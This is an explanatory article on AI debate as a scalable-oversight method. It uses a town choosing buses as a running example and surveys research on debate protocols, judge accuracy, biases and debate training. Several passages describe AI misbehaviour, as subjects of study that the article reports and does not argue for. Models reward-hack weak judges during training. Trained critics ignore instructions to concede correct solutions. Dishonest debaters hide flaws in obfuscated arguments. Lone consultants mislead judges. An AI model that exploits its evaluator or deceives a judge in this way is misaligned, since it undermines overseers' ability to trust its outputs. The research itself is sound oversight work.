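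The agents also need to bring something different to the discussion. *PACE* notes that the data-processing inequality applies here too, so agents with identical evidence can't add information by talking, though talking can still help them reason better. Three agents that have read only the brochure can't learn of the operator's measurements by debating its 5%. If one of them has read the operator's study, it can give the others the temperatures and the source, and they can open the study themselves before they vote.

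## How does a debate between two advocates and a judge work?

In an advocate debate, a judge makes the final decision. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) calls this judge-mediated debate, to distinguish it from peer debates that end in a vote. The judge can be a person or a model, and often knows less than the advocates.

### The bus debate, turn by turn

Suppose the town's two advocates, one for electric buses and one for the diesels, have received the workers' reports. They follow the rules used in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). The debate has three rounds, both advocates write at the same time, and each speech has at most 150 words. As in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025), each round has a different purpose, and each rebuttal must quote the exact claim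 it attacks.

| Round | What each advocate receives | What the judge receives |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | The rules, the question, its assigned side and the workers' reports | Nothing |
| Rebuttal | The same, plus both openings | Nothing |
| Final speech | The same, plus both openings and both rebuttals | Nothing |
| Verdict | Nothing | The question, the two answers and all six speeches |

Each advocate can also reason in a private scratchpad that neither the opponent nor the judge sees.

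In its opening, the advocate for electric buses quotes the brochure's 5% loss and concludes that 40 buses can cover every route. The advocate for the diesels quotes the operator's 30% loss, which leaves too little range for the longest route. Neither advocate responds to the other yet, because neither has seen the other's opening.

In the rebuttals, the advocate for the diesels quotes the sentence about the 5% and objects that the figure comes from a manufacturer's brochure and isn't backed by any measurement. The advocate for electric buses responds to the 30% by proposing a short daytime charge, and adds that other towns kept their timetables after switching.

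In its final speech, the advocate for the diesels points out that those towns bought extra buses, and that no worker has reported whether the grid can supply daytime charging. The advocate for electric buses is writing at the same time, so it cannot reply. It argues that fuel savings would pay for a few more buses.

The judge now has up to 900 words to read. It can easily see the conflict between 5% and 30%, and the plan for 40 buses looks unsafe. A larger electric fleet might still be better than keeping the diesels, but if the rules allow only two answers, the judge will probably choose the diesels.

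### What the designer can change

The advocates could also take turns. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) calls a debate sequential if the second advocate sees the first one's speech from the same round. If the advocate for electric buses spoke second, it could answer the point about the grid. It would also have the last word, which may sway the judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) uses simultaneous turns for this reason. Another remedy is to hold the debate twice with the order reversed, but the judge then has twice as much to read.

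The designer can also let an advocate choose its side. In the open debates of Kenton and colleagues, one advocate defends the answer its model gives when asked directly, and the other defends the opposite answer. Assigned sides guarantee that both answers get a defence, but one advocate may have to defend an answer that its model would call false. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found that advocates argue less persuasively in that position, so a model that already favours electric buses might make a weak case for the diesels. Models trained to be truthful may also end up arguing for the same position in different words. Carro and colleagues therefore require each advocate to keep to one consistent line of argument.

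In many experiments the judge cannot see the evidence. Khan and colleagues gave the advocates a science-fiction story of about 7,000 tokens and asked the judge a question about it without showing it the story. This represents a future in which AI systems may know more than the people supervising them. The town has no such reason to hide the workers' reports from the judge. If the judge had them, it could see that one report is missing, though it would have more to read.

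A judge that can't see the source needs some protection against invented quotations. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, a program compared each quotation with the story and marked it as verified only if the words matched, and the judge was told to trust only verified quotations. This stops an advocate from inventing evidence, but not from quoting selectively. A quotation that other towns "kept their timetables" would pass even if it left out the words about extra buses that followed.

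Model judges tend to favour longer arguments, so word limits prevent an advocate from winning by writing more. Carro and colleagues allow only 100 words per turn, to keep human judges attentive. A tight limit leaves little room for qualifications, such as the type of heating in the buses that lost 30%. Extra rounds give the advocates more chances to reply, but Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between one round and three. The designer can also let the judge ask questions after each round, so the town's judge could ask about the grid before the final speeches.

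### When the judge may answer "unresolved"

A third possible verdict would let the judge withhold a decision until the town has a grid study. Giovannelli and Kent (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains*, give an exact rule for such a verdict. Their system is for questions without an agreed answer, such as whether free will exists. Agents with different philosophical outlooks challenge one another's beliefs and defend their own. A separate agent, the adjudicator, gives each challenge and each rebuttal a mark from 0 to 1 for logic and another for ethics. It then combines the marks:

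```
score = w(logic) · logic mark  +  w(ethics) · ethics mark

challenger ahead by at least τ   -> critique valid
defender ahead by at least τ     -> rebuttal valid
otherwise                        -> unresolved
```

The two weights add up to 1, and τ is the smallest lead that counts as a win.

Suppose the challenge is that the fleet of 40 relies on a brochure, and it gets 0.8 for logic and 0.5 for ethics. The rebuttal stresses clean air for residents, and gets 0.5 for logic and 0.7 for ethics. With τ = 0.1, the verdict depends on the weights:

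| Weights (logic, ethics) | Challenge | Rebuttal | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 | Critique valid |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.60 | Unresolved |
| 0 and 1 | 0.50 | 0.70 | Rebuttal valid |

Giovannelli and Kent saw a similar reversal in their own debates on free will. An agent that accepted only observable evidence won when the adjudicator scored only logic, or logic and ethics together. An agent that accepted faith as a source of knowledge won when the adjudicator scored only ethics, although the arguments were similar. For a question about the range of a bus, the adjudicator could reasonably give ethics no weight.

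After an unresolved exchange, the defender must add the open question to its written belief, where opponents can challenge it in later rounds.

But the rule depends only on the gap between the two scores. If τ is 0.1, an argument that scores 0.3 beats one that scores 0.1, even though both are poor. A developer could prevent this by requiring a minimum score to win. The rule can also return "unresolved" both when the two arguments are excellent and when they are hopeless.

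### Why the honest side should have an advantage

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. The proposal rests on the claim that, in debate, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A debater defending a false answer has to support it with further claims, and the opponent only has to show that one of them is wrong.

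In one example, two agents debate where someone should go on holiday. One proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. If both agents always choose their strongest reply, the judge only has to assess the point on which the exchange ends, rather than compare every destination in the world.

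Irving and colleagues support the idea with a result from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory a computer needs to solve them. They replace the human judge with a program *H* that reads a question *q* and what the agents have said, and answers yes or no. The program is fast, meaning that its running time grows only as a polynomial (such as *n*² or *n*³) in the length of the question. The number of statements determines which problems it can settle:

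```
no statement:      H(q) = yes
one statement:     there is an x such that H(q, x) = yes
a reply to it:     there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = yes
```

The first line covers problems the judge can solve alone, and the second covers problems whose solutions it can check. In the third, the first agent wins only if its statement *x* survives every possible reply *y*. If the number of turns can also grow polynomially, debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if the calculation takes exponentially long.

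A weak judge can settle a large question if the debate narrows it to a small one. Suppose an advocate claims that the 1,024 trips in a bus operator's log used 60,000 kWh of electricity. It must also give a figure for each half of the log, and the judge checks that the two figures add up to the total. If the total is false, at least one of the half figures must be false too, and the opponent says which. The advocate then splits that half in the same way. After ten splits the dispute concerns a single trip, and the judge can settle it by reading one line of the log. Irving and colleagues use the same method to count prime numbers in ranges with far too many numbers to check one by one.

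*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) finds that, in theory, a judge needs to inspect very few bits of a debate's transcript.

The PSPACE result assumes that both agents play perfectly, with unlimited computing power, and that the judge never makes a mistake on the small question left at the end. Human judges may be biased or may not understand that final question. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy. The assumption about computing power also matters because the opponent has to find the false half of a claim. In the log example, the opponent can do this by adding up the trips, which takes a computer a moment, but for some other questions nobody can do it in any reasonable time.

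### When neither side can find the flaw

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano tested debate with people, mostly on physics questions, and kept finding tricks that helped the dishonest side. For example, a debater could make a vague statement and decide later what it had meant. They countered this with cross-examination, in which the opponent can question a copy of the debater saved when it made the statement. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument was later attacked.

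Researchers found no remedy for what they call obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater builds a long argument with a few false steps that neither debater can locate. Cross-examination doesn't help, because the dishonest debater has no hidden knowledge to reveal.

In their simplest example, the debate is about whether RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits, has any prime factors other than itself. A quick test shows that it does, but no known practical method can find them. The dishonest debater picks a number *X* and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below *X* and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but can't say which without knowing where the factors are.

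In the town's debate, an advocate might present a charging plan with 200 steps, one of which is wrong. The opponent may have evidence from another town's experience that the plan must fail, but if it picks a step at random, it has only a 0.5% chance of finding the error. The judge hears one side call the plan sound and the other insist it contains a mistake somewhere. A correct 200-step plan could lead to the same exchange, and in both cases nearly every step the judge checks turns out to be right.

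Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough for the judge to search for flaws, or robust enough that it could fail only through many errors at once.

### The prover and the estimator

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, build a protocol around this second condition. It no longer requires the opponent to find the flaw:

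1. One agent, the prover, claims an answer. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that it is right.
2. The prover divides the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a probability for each subclaim.
4. The prover picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right.
5. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until it is simple enough for the judge to decide.

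The prover earns points in proportion to the size of the errors it finds in the estimator's probabilities, and loses points if it gets the direction of an error wrong. It also earns points at the start if the estimator assigns a high probability to the prover's answer.

Suppose the prover divides a false claim into ten subclaims, and neither agent knows which one is false. The estimator gives each a 10% chance of being false. The prover must pick one and will probably pick a true one, for which the estimator's probability is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover hides the flaw the same way again, the estimator will be off by at most one point in the next round, so the prover gains almost nothing from the confusion it created.

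Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator wins on average against a dishonest prover while using not much more computation than its opponent. However, each additional subclaim multiplies the upper limit on the estimator's computation by roughly eight.

An honest prover can also lose if its argument is delicate. Suppose the charging plan is correct and the estimator gives each of its 200 steps a 99% chance of being right. If the steps are independent, the whole plan has only a 13% chance of being right. The guarantee for honest provers therefore requires a stable argument, with stability measured by a number ρ. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ · ε.

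If two-thirds of the studies of a drug show that it works, a quarter of those positive studies must be wrong before the majority changes, so ρ is 4. If only 50 of 99 studies show that it works, one mistake is enough to change the majority, so ρ is 50. In the charging plan every step must be right, so ρ is 200. An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which made its main theorem wrong. The July 2026 version corrects this.

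In October 2026, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) introduced a simpler protocol. The first debater divides its claim into subclaims and states which are true. The second can either win by showing that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, or pick a subclaim to examine. If the claim is false and the argument is stable, many subclaims must be false, so random picks will find one. In the drug example, each pick has at least a one in four chance of finding a false subclaim. The chance of doing so at all three levels is at least 1 in 64, so 200 attempts would expose a lie about 96% of the time. If each claim had 99 subclaims, checking every subclaim at the third level would mean examining 970,299 of them.

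This guarantee holds for each question, while the earlier one holds only on average. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better without further assumptions about human judgment. Both protocols still treat the judge's answers to the final small questions as correct.

For the town, these results suggest breaking the case into parts that still hold if a detail is wrong. An argument for electric buses that holds for any winter loss up to 35% is much easier to judge than one that depends on 40 buses, a 5% loss and 200 charging steps all being right.

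### What the format leaves out

The best answer may be one that neither advocate was assigned. The town could replace diesel buses only on the short routes, which the new buses could cover even after losing 30% of their range, and keep diesels on the longest route. An advocate that discovers this in the second round can't propose it without abandoning its side. In the original proposal by Irving and colleagues, agents choose their own answers, but an agent that switches later still loses. If the agent that proposed Alaska changes to Hawaii after hearing about Bali, the judge should rule against it, because Bali has already beaten its first answer.

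An advocate also has no reason to mention a fact that helps neither side. Suppose one of the workers reports that a national subsidy for town buses will end next year, whichever buses the town runs. This could matter more to the budget than the choice of engine, but using 20 of 150 words on it would not help either advocate's case. A judge that sees only the speeches would never learn of it. The designer could give the judge the workers' reports, or add an agent whose only task is to list what both sides omitted.

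Debate also tends to follow one line of evidence, while many decisions depend on the combined weight of several. Irving and colleagues suggest that one side summarize all the evidence and the other challenge any part of the summary. This works well if the considerations can simply be added together, but the researchers are unsure whether it works when they combine in more complicated ways.

Advocates also have little reason to admit uncertainty about their own case, and they may underestimate it. Prasad and Nguyen had ten models hold 60 debates on policy and privately estimate their chances of winning after each speech. The average estimate rose from 72.9% after the openings to 83.3% at the end. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides estimated at least a 75% chance of winning. When models debated copies of themselves and were told that their chances were exactly 50%, their estimates still rose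 to 57.1%. These figures measure confidence in winning, not in the truth of the answer, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. But the results suggest that a judge can't rely on the advocates to reveal how close a question is.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) objects that debate always leaves the judge with a disagreement to decide, and proposes a procedure modelled on mediation instead. Irving and colleagues would keep the contest but reward an agent that admits ignorance and can show that the ignorance is justified. In the town's debate, an advocate could then argue that nobody can answer the question without a grid study, and win unless its opponent produced evidence about the grid. If the judge rewarded such admissions too readily, every debate would end with the claim that nobody can know. Designers would notice that quickly, but they would find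 it harder to notice when an agent should have admitted ignorance and its opponent failed to point this out.

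## Do judges get closer to the truth after hearing a debate?

Researchers test whether debate helps by giving a judge questions with known answers and comparing its accuracy after a debate with its accuracy when it answers alone. Many also compare debate with consultancy, in which a single agent argues for an assigned answer and the judge questions it, to see whether having an opponent improves the judge's accuracy.

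### Judges that can't see the evidence

In 2024, Khan and colleagues found a large benefit for judges who had to answer questions about a story they couldn't read:

| Judge | Alone | After consultancy | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

A model judge that could read the story was right 92.5% of the time, so debate made up for much, but not all, of the missing text.

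More persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, but more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. Consultants argue for the wrong answer half of the time. If the judge accepts a right answer with probability *c* and a wrong one with probability *w*, then

accuracy after consultancy = (*c* + 1 − *w*) / 2

A consultant that always convinces the judge raises both *c* and *w* to 1, which lowers accuracy to 50%. In a debate, an equally persuasive opponent argues against the wrong answer. People may not notice when a lone advocate is misleading them. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), a model was as persuasive for falsehoods as for truths when people were unsure of the answer, but less persuasive for falsehoods when they were already confident of the truth.

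Also in 2024, Kenton and colleagues extended the comparison to nine tasks, including mathematics, coding and logic. Debate beat consultancy on all of them. When the judge couldn't see the source text, debate also beat the judge answering alone, but it was no better than giving the judge the text. On tasks where nothing was hidden, debate had little or no advantage over the judge answering alone. The town should therefore give its judge the workers' reports before it tries a debate about them.

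In another version of the experiment, the first agent chose which answer to defend. Without an opponent, the judge was equally easy to convince whether the agent's answer was right or wrong. With an opponent, the judge rejected wrong answers much more often and right answers slightly more often. An opponent is therefore most useful when the first agent is wrong, but the developer usually can't know in advance whether it is.

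### An experiment with 507 people

In October 2026, Carro and colleagues reported experiments in which most of the judges knew little about the subject, though nobody hid a text from them. The researchers chose ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). For each development, they wrote ten pairs of statements, with one true and one false statement in each pair. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated each pair over three turns.

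The five experiments had 507 participants in total. About half started with a true general belief about their topic and half with a false one. For example, someone who wrongly thinks supersonic aircraft never existed will probably also think that US policy in the 1970s concerned exploratory research, when it actually restricted an existing market. In the basic experiment, each person chose a statement, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, read one debate and chose again.

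| What people read | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| A debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| A consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| A debate, followed by a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% |

Only the improvement in the first row is statistically significant. The debate group also started ten points below the consultancy group, so it had more mistakes to correct. Comparing only the final scores reduces debate's advantage to about nine points. An accuracy of 57.6% is still not much better than the 50% expected from guessing.

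The last row shows results from a test of whether a correction spreads to other beliefs. After reading the debate about US policy, for example, a person might have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. Carro and colleagues take the similar final scores in the two debate groups as a sign that the benefit carries over. This evidence is weak, because 58.4% was not significantly better than chance, and the true difference between the groups could be as large as 13 to 15 points in either direction.

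People's confidence after the debate helped predict whether they were right. In a larger pool of participants, 61.3% were right after a debate, compared with 74.0% of those who rated their confidence at 75 or higher. Raising the threshold to 85 increased accuracy only to 75.0% and left 27.6% of the judgments. The town could act on confident verdicts and send the rest back for more research, but about one in four confident verdicts would still be wrong.

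### The same debates with model judges

Carro and colleagues also gave the debates to language models. These are the results for models that received no instructions about what to believe:

| Judge | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
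| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma, a small open model, are statistically significant. The loss for Claude Sonnet 4 is not, although its drop after consultancy, from 84.4% to 76.6%, is significant.

The models probably knew many of the facts from their training, so they had less to learn from the debate than people did. As in peer debate, judges that start mostly right also have fewer mistakes to correct and more right answers to lose. Prior knowledge can't be the whole explanation, though, because GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 started equally close to the truth, and after the debate one was closer and the other further away.

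In another version, the researchers assigned each model judge a true or false general belief, to imitate the people in the first experiment. After the debate, Claude Sonnet 4's answers moved further toward the assigned belief. Its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% with a true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with a false one. But Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy with a false belief rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. The researchers had told the judges to answer from the assigned perspective and also to revise it if the debate gave strong reasons, so the answers may show which instruction each judge followed more closely rather than how good the arguments were.

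### Panels of judges

Several judges can vote on a debate, just as several agents can vote on an answer. Carro and colleagues calculated what groups of their human participants would have decided by majority vote. The majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. When confident participants' votes were given more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the highest final score in the human experiments. Both results came from regrouping judgments already collected, without any extra discussion.

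Discussing a debate after reading it did not measurably improve judges' accuracy. In one experiment, small groups of people read a debate and then talked about it with a coordinator for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the conversation and 62.2% after it. People who discussed the debate with two language models improved from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could be chance.

Discussion could make panels of models less accurate. Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, some assigned a true belief and some a false one, had to reach a consensus after the debate. This lowered the panels' accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. The drop came from panels where most judges had started with the true belief, whose accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9%. Judges in the minority gave in 53.8% of the time, and judges in the majority 5.1%.

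When judges did not have to agree, those in the minority kept their answers more often, but those who were right still gave up their answer more often than those who were wrong (25.8% versus 17.7%). In panels made up of different models, minority judges who were right gave up less often than those who were wrong (18.7% versus 25.8%). Discussion raised the accuracy of mixed seven-judge panels from 58.3% to 64.3%, but did not improve the accuracy of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4. The mixed judges also had different invented personal backgrounds, so it isn't clear whether the variety of models or of backgrounds helped. The researchers did not test whether voting, which would take less computation than discussion, works in mixed panels.

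Seven judges did not do significantly better than three in any version. If the town wants a panel, three judges that vote separately and state their confidence are a better starting point than seven that negotiate.

### A critic that is free to agree

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, published in May 2026, reports more favourable results for model judges. One agent solves a problem and argues for its solution. A critic reads the solution and decides whether to agree. The judge, a weaker model, sees the problem, the solution and both agents' arguments, and decides whether the solution is correct. In the comparison condition, the first agent still chooses its own solution, but there is no critic.

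The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual logic puzzles from the test ARC-AGI-2. The score gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong solutions, so a judge can't do well by approving everything. The last two columns show how often judges that reached a correct verdict had checked the solution themselves:

| Debater and judge | Task | Change in score with a critic | Checked, no critic | Checked, with critic |
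|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5 122B, Qwen3.5 35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss 120B, gpt-oss 20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5 35B, Qwen3 4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The first three gains are statistically significant, although a simpler prompt cut the third to 7.3 points. In these pairs, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to check. For example, a critic might give an input that makes a program produce the wrong result, and the judge can work through that input. In the last two pairs, the critic was no better at this than the judge. The judge also did less checking when given a critique and tended to summarize it.

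Most of the benefit came from the judge approving fewer wrong solutions. The share it approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points in the three successful pairs, while it rejected correct solutions about as often as before. In a test on code only, adding a second independent advocate for a solution did not produce the same gain, so the benefit did not simply come from more computation.

Later rebuttals made almost no difference to the verdict. Judges that read only the opening statements agreed with judges that read the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. A developer can therefore save money by asking a critic for only one assessment.

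In the successful pairs, the judge's score was within three points of the critic's. A developer who trusts the critic could use its assessment and leave out the judge. The judge is worth including when the developer trusts the weaker model more, which is the situation studied in research on supervising powerful AI.

These conditions are a hypothesis, since they are based on only five pairs. Errors in the answer keys can also mislead researchers. In a follow-up, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, the team reports that the keys for several datasets were often wrong. It corrected one set and abandoned others. With a wrong key, a correct verdict is scored as a mistake, and a critic that spots a real error can look unreliable.

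### Do the two studies conflict?

The results of Carro and colleagues seem to contradict these, because Claude Sonnet 4 did no better after debate than after consultancy. But the judges faced different tasks:

| | Carro and colleagues | *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Which of two factual statements is true? | Is this solution correct? |
| Who chooses the sides | The researchers | The agents |
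| What the judge can check | Little beyond its own memory | The problem and the proposed solution |

In the first study, one debater always had to defend a false statement, and a judge that couldn't recall the facts could only compare how convincing the two sides sounded. In the second, the judge could check an objection against the problem, and the critic didn't have to invent one if the solution was sound. Both studies also include pairs of models for which debate didn't help. The results are therefore compatible. But no experiment has yet tested the same models and judges under both sets of conditions, so it is unclear which difference matters most.

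In the town's debate, the judge can check some claims but not others. If one advocate says that the operator measured its 30% loss in buses with electric heating, the judge can look this up in the winter-range worker's report. But if the other says that battery prices will fall sharply within five years, the judge has nothing to check this against.

### Who speaks first, and who speaks better

Some legal disputes have no agreed answer, so the outcome may depend heavily on how the two sides argue. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) took 15 cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which appeal judges had disagreed. Four models wrote 1,200 arguments for the two sides. Twenty model judges, some the same model with different reasoning settings, then decided the cases after reading one argument from each side.

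Every advocate argued for both sides at random, so if its skill made no difference, it should win half of its contests. The researchers measured the departure from this:

persuadability = |*m*₁ − *m*₂| / 2*n*

Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two advocates' wins in *n* contests. If one advocate wins 75 of 100 contests, the result is 50/200, or 0.25. Averaged across all pairs of advocates, the stronger one won between 58% and 71% of the time, depending on the judge. When the best advocate met the worst, this rose to between 63% and over 90%.

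Some of this influence is legitimate, since a judge should respond to a better argument. In all eight comparisons between two copies of the same advocate, the copy that was also given a summary of the arguments from the real case won more often, which suggests that legal content matters. But the differences were small, so style or fluency may account for much of the rest of the influence.

The order of the arguments should make no difference, yet reversing it changed between 11% and 58% of verdicts. The table compares this with a second test, in which the judge first decided a case without any arguments. In a new prompt, it then read only an argument for the opposite result:

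| Judge | Changed when the order was reversed | Changed after a one-sided argument |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11% | 7–11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 14–17% | 17–19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16–18% | 11–18% |
| DeepSeek chat model | 16% | 76% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 58% | 82% |

Only eight of the twenty judges consistently preferred the first or the second speaker. A developer who checks only whether the first speaker wins half the time would miss the other twelve. GPT-5 nano passes that check, with 51% of its verdicts going to the first speaker, but it changes its verdict at least as often as a judge that chooses at random.

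GPT-5 nano also had one of the lowest persuadability scores when it heard both sides. The one-sided test suggests that this was because it couldn't tell which argument was stronger, not because it judged independently. The large closed models were hard to sway in both tests, which is better evidence of independent judgment. But one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, abandoned its own earlier decision after a one-sided argument in 55% to 66% of cases when the prompt also contained that decision. Developers should therefore avoid sending a verdict back to the judge with an objection from only the losing side.

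The town can protect itself simply by running the judge twice, with the speeches in opposite order, and treating the question as unresolved if the verdicts differ. With a judge like GPT-5.1, about one close case in six or seven would be unresolved. The two advocates should also run on the same model, or the town may learn only which model argues better.

Human judges also need protection from being swayed by how a debate is presented. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports that presentation alone moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points in a study of 369 people.

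### Training with debate

In the experiments so far, the debaters were finished models that followed instructions. The original proposal was to train models through debate by rewarding them for convincing the judge. In an early attempt, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), a model practised debating against itself, which raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points.

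During training, a model that earns rewards from a weaker judge can learn to exploit the judge's errors instead of improving its answers. This is called reward hacking. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a critic prevents it. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model's verdicts serve as the reward.

They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics. The same model wrote solutions and criticised them, while the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged the results and stayed unchanged. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes accepted it, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25. The researchers kept the correct answers out of this training and used them only to measure progress:

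| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge without a critic | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| The correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic therefore closed about 45% of the gap between an ordinary judge and a perfect one (2.1 of 4.7 points). The more important difference appeared after accuracy peaked. As training continued, the judge without a critic accepted more and more wrong solutions and the solver's accuracy fell, while the judge with a critic stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy held steady. In areas without an answer key, a developer can't see when accuracy has peaked, so a method that keeps accuracy near its peak is safer than one that requires stopping training at the right moment.

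A rebuttal from the solver added nothing with the normal judge. When the researchers weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning at length, the rebuttal kept the judge's verdicts reliable for longer, and accuracy nearly matched that of the normal judge with a critic alone. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found rebuttals useless, but the two results are compatible because that paper tested finished models and did not measure the value of rebuttals for training.

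The critic could also exploit the judge. When its critiques had no length limit, it soon won almost every debate, whether or not the solution was correct. Limits of 50 to 150 words restored the balance. The researchers also told some critics to confirm correct solutions, but the reward for winning overrode that instruction, and by the end of training those critics rarely conceded.

Arcadia Alignment tried a cheaper approximation of these experiments on 28 coding, logic and proof questions. A model wrote 50 solutions to each question, and the researchers favoured those that a weak judge rated most highly. On the coding questions, stronger selection made the chosen solutions less accurate because the judge increasingly favoured convincing mistakes. Adding a critic removed this effect. Also selecting the most effective critiques made almost no further difference, which suggests that an ordinary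 critic may be enough, though the test was too small to rule out a modest benefit. A rebuttal round helped with coding and logic but hurt with formal proofs.

All this evidence comes from tasks whose answers a program can check. Whether to replace a town's buses is partly a question of value or judgment, and Kenton and colleagues warn that a judge may find it much harder on such questions to tell sound reasoning from reasoning that is only plausible.

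### When to add a judge

A developer can estimate a judge's effect before relying on it by testing it on past questions whose answers are now known. Suppose a pipeline answered 80 of 100 such questions correctly. If the judge corrects 8 of the 20 wrong answers and changes 4 of the 80 right ones to wrong ones, the total rises to 84. If it still corrects 8 but makes 12 right answers wrong, the total falls to 76.

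The experiments suggest that a debate is likely to do more good than harm when it gives the judge a fact it lacked or points to an error it can check. The critic should be better than the judge at finding errors and free to say it found none. If the judge can read the evidence itself, the developer should first test how well it does without a debate.

A judge is likely to add errors when it already knows most of the answers, hears only one side, or has to choose between claims it can't check. The problem gets worse when one advocate is more capable than the other, or when a panel of judges must reach a consensus. Developers can easily create most of these conditions by accident. For instance, a developer who wants to save money might use a cheaper model for one side of the debate, or ask several copies of the same judge to agree on a verdict.

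In the town's case, a judge would be most useful in the dispute over winter range, because it could open both the brochure and the operator's study. A second run with the order reversed would show whether its verdict is stable.

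## When does a team of agents beat a single agent?

Every worker, vote and judge uses tokens that a single agent could have used to work on the question. Anthropic reported a 90.2% gain from its team of research agents, but that result doesn't show how much of the gain came from dividing the work and how much came from using more tokens. To separate the two effects, researchers have to give a single agent and a team the same models, tools and budget.

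Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tried to do this in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. The first version covered 180 combinations of model, design and benchmark, according to Kim and Liu's (2026) summary for Google Research. The revised version covers 260. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study as *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026).

### Five designs on six benchmarks

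The researchers compared one agent with four kinds of team. A turn in this table is one exchange of reasoning and response:

| Design | How the agents work together | Average success | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | | 46.6% | 7.2 |
| Independent | Three agents work separately, and the system joins their outputs without comparing them | 37.0% | 11.4 |
| Peer debate | Three agents exchange answers over three rounds | 47.7% | 26.1 |
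| Central orchestrator | An orchestrator directs three workers for up to five rounds | 46.3% | 27.7 |
| Hybrid | The same, with some direct messages between workers | 45.2% | 44.3 |

The nine models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and ranged from small ones, such as GPT-5 nano, to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Averaged over all benchmarks and team designs, the teams scored 0.3% below the single agent, which is practically no change. But the results differed greatly between tasks:

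| Benchmark | One agent | Best team | Weakest team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent (questions for a financial analyst) | 34.9% | 63.1%, orchestrator | about 55%, independent |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | 34.7%, peer debate | about 21%, independent |
| Workbench (office tasks with 16 tools) | 62.9% | 66.4%, peer debate | about 56%, independent |
| Terminal-Bench (computer administration) | 34.4% | 35.0%, independent | 27.8%, orchestrator |
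| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 52.2% | 51.1%, hybrid | 44.4%, independent |
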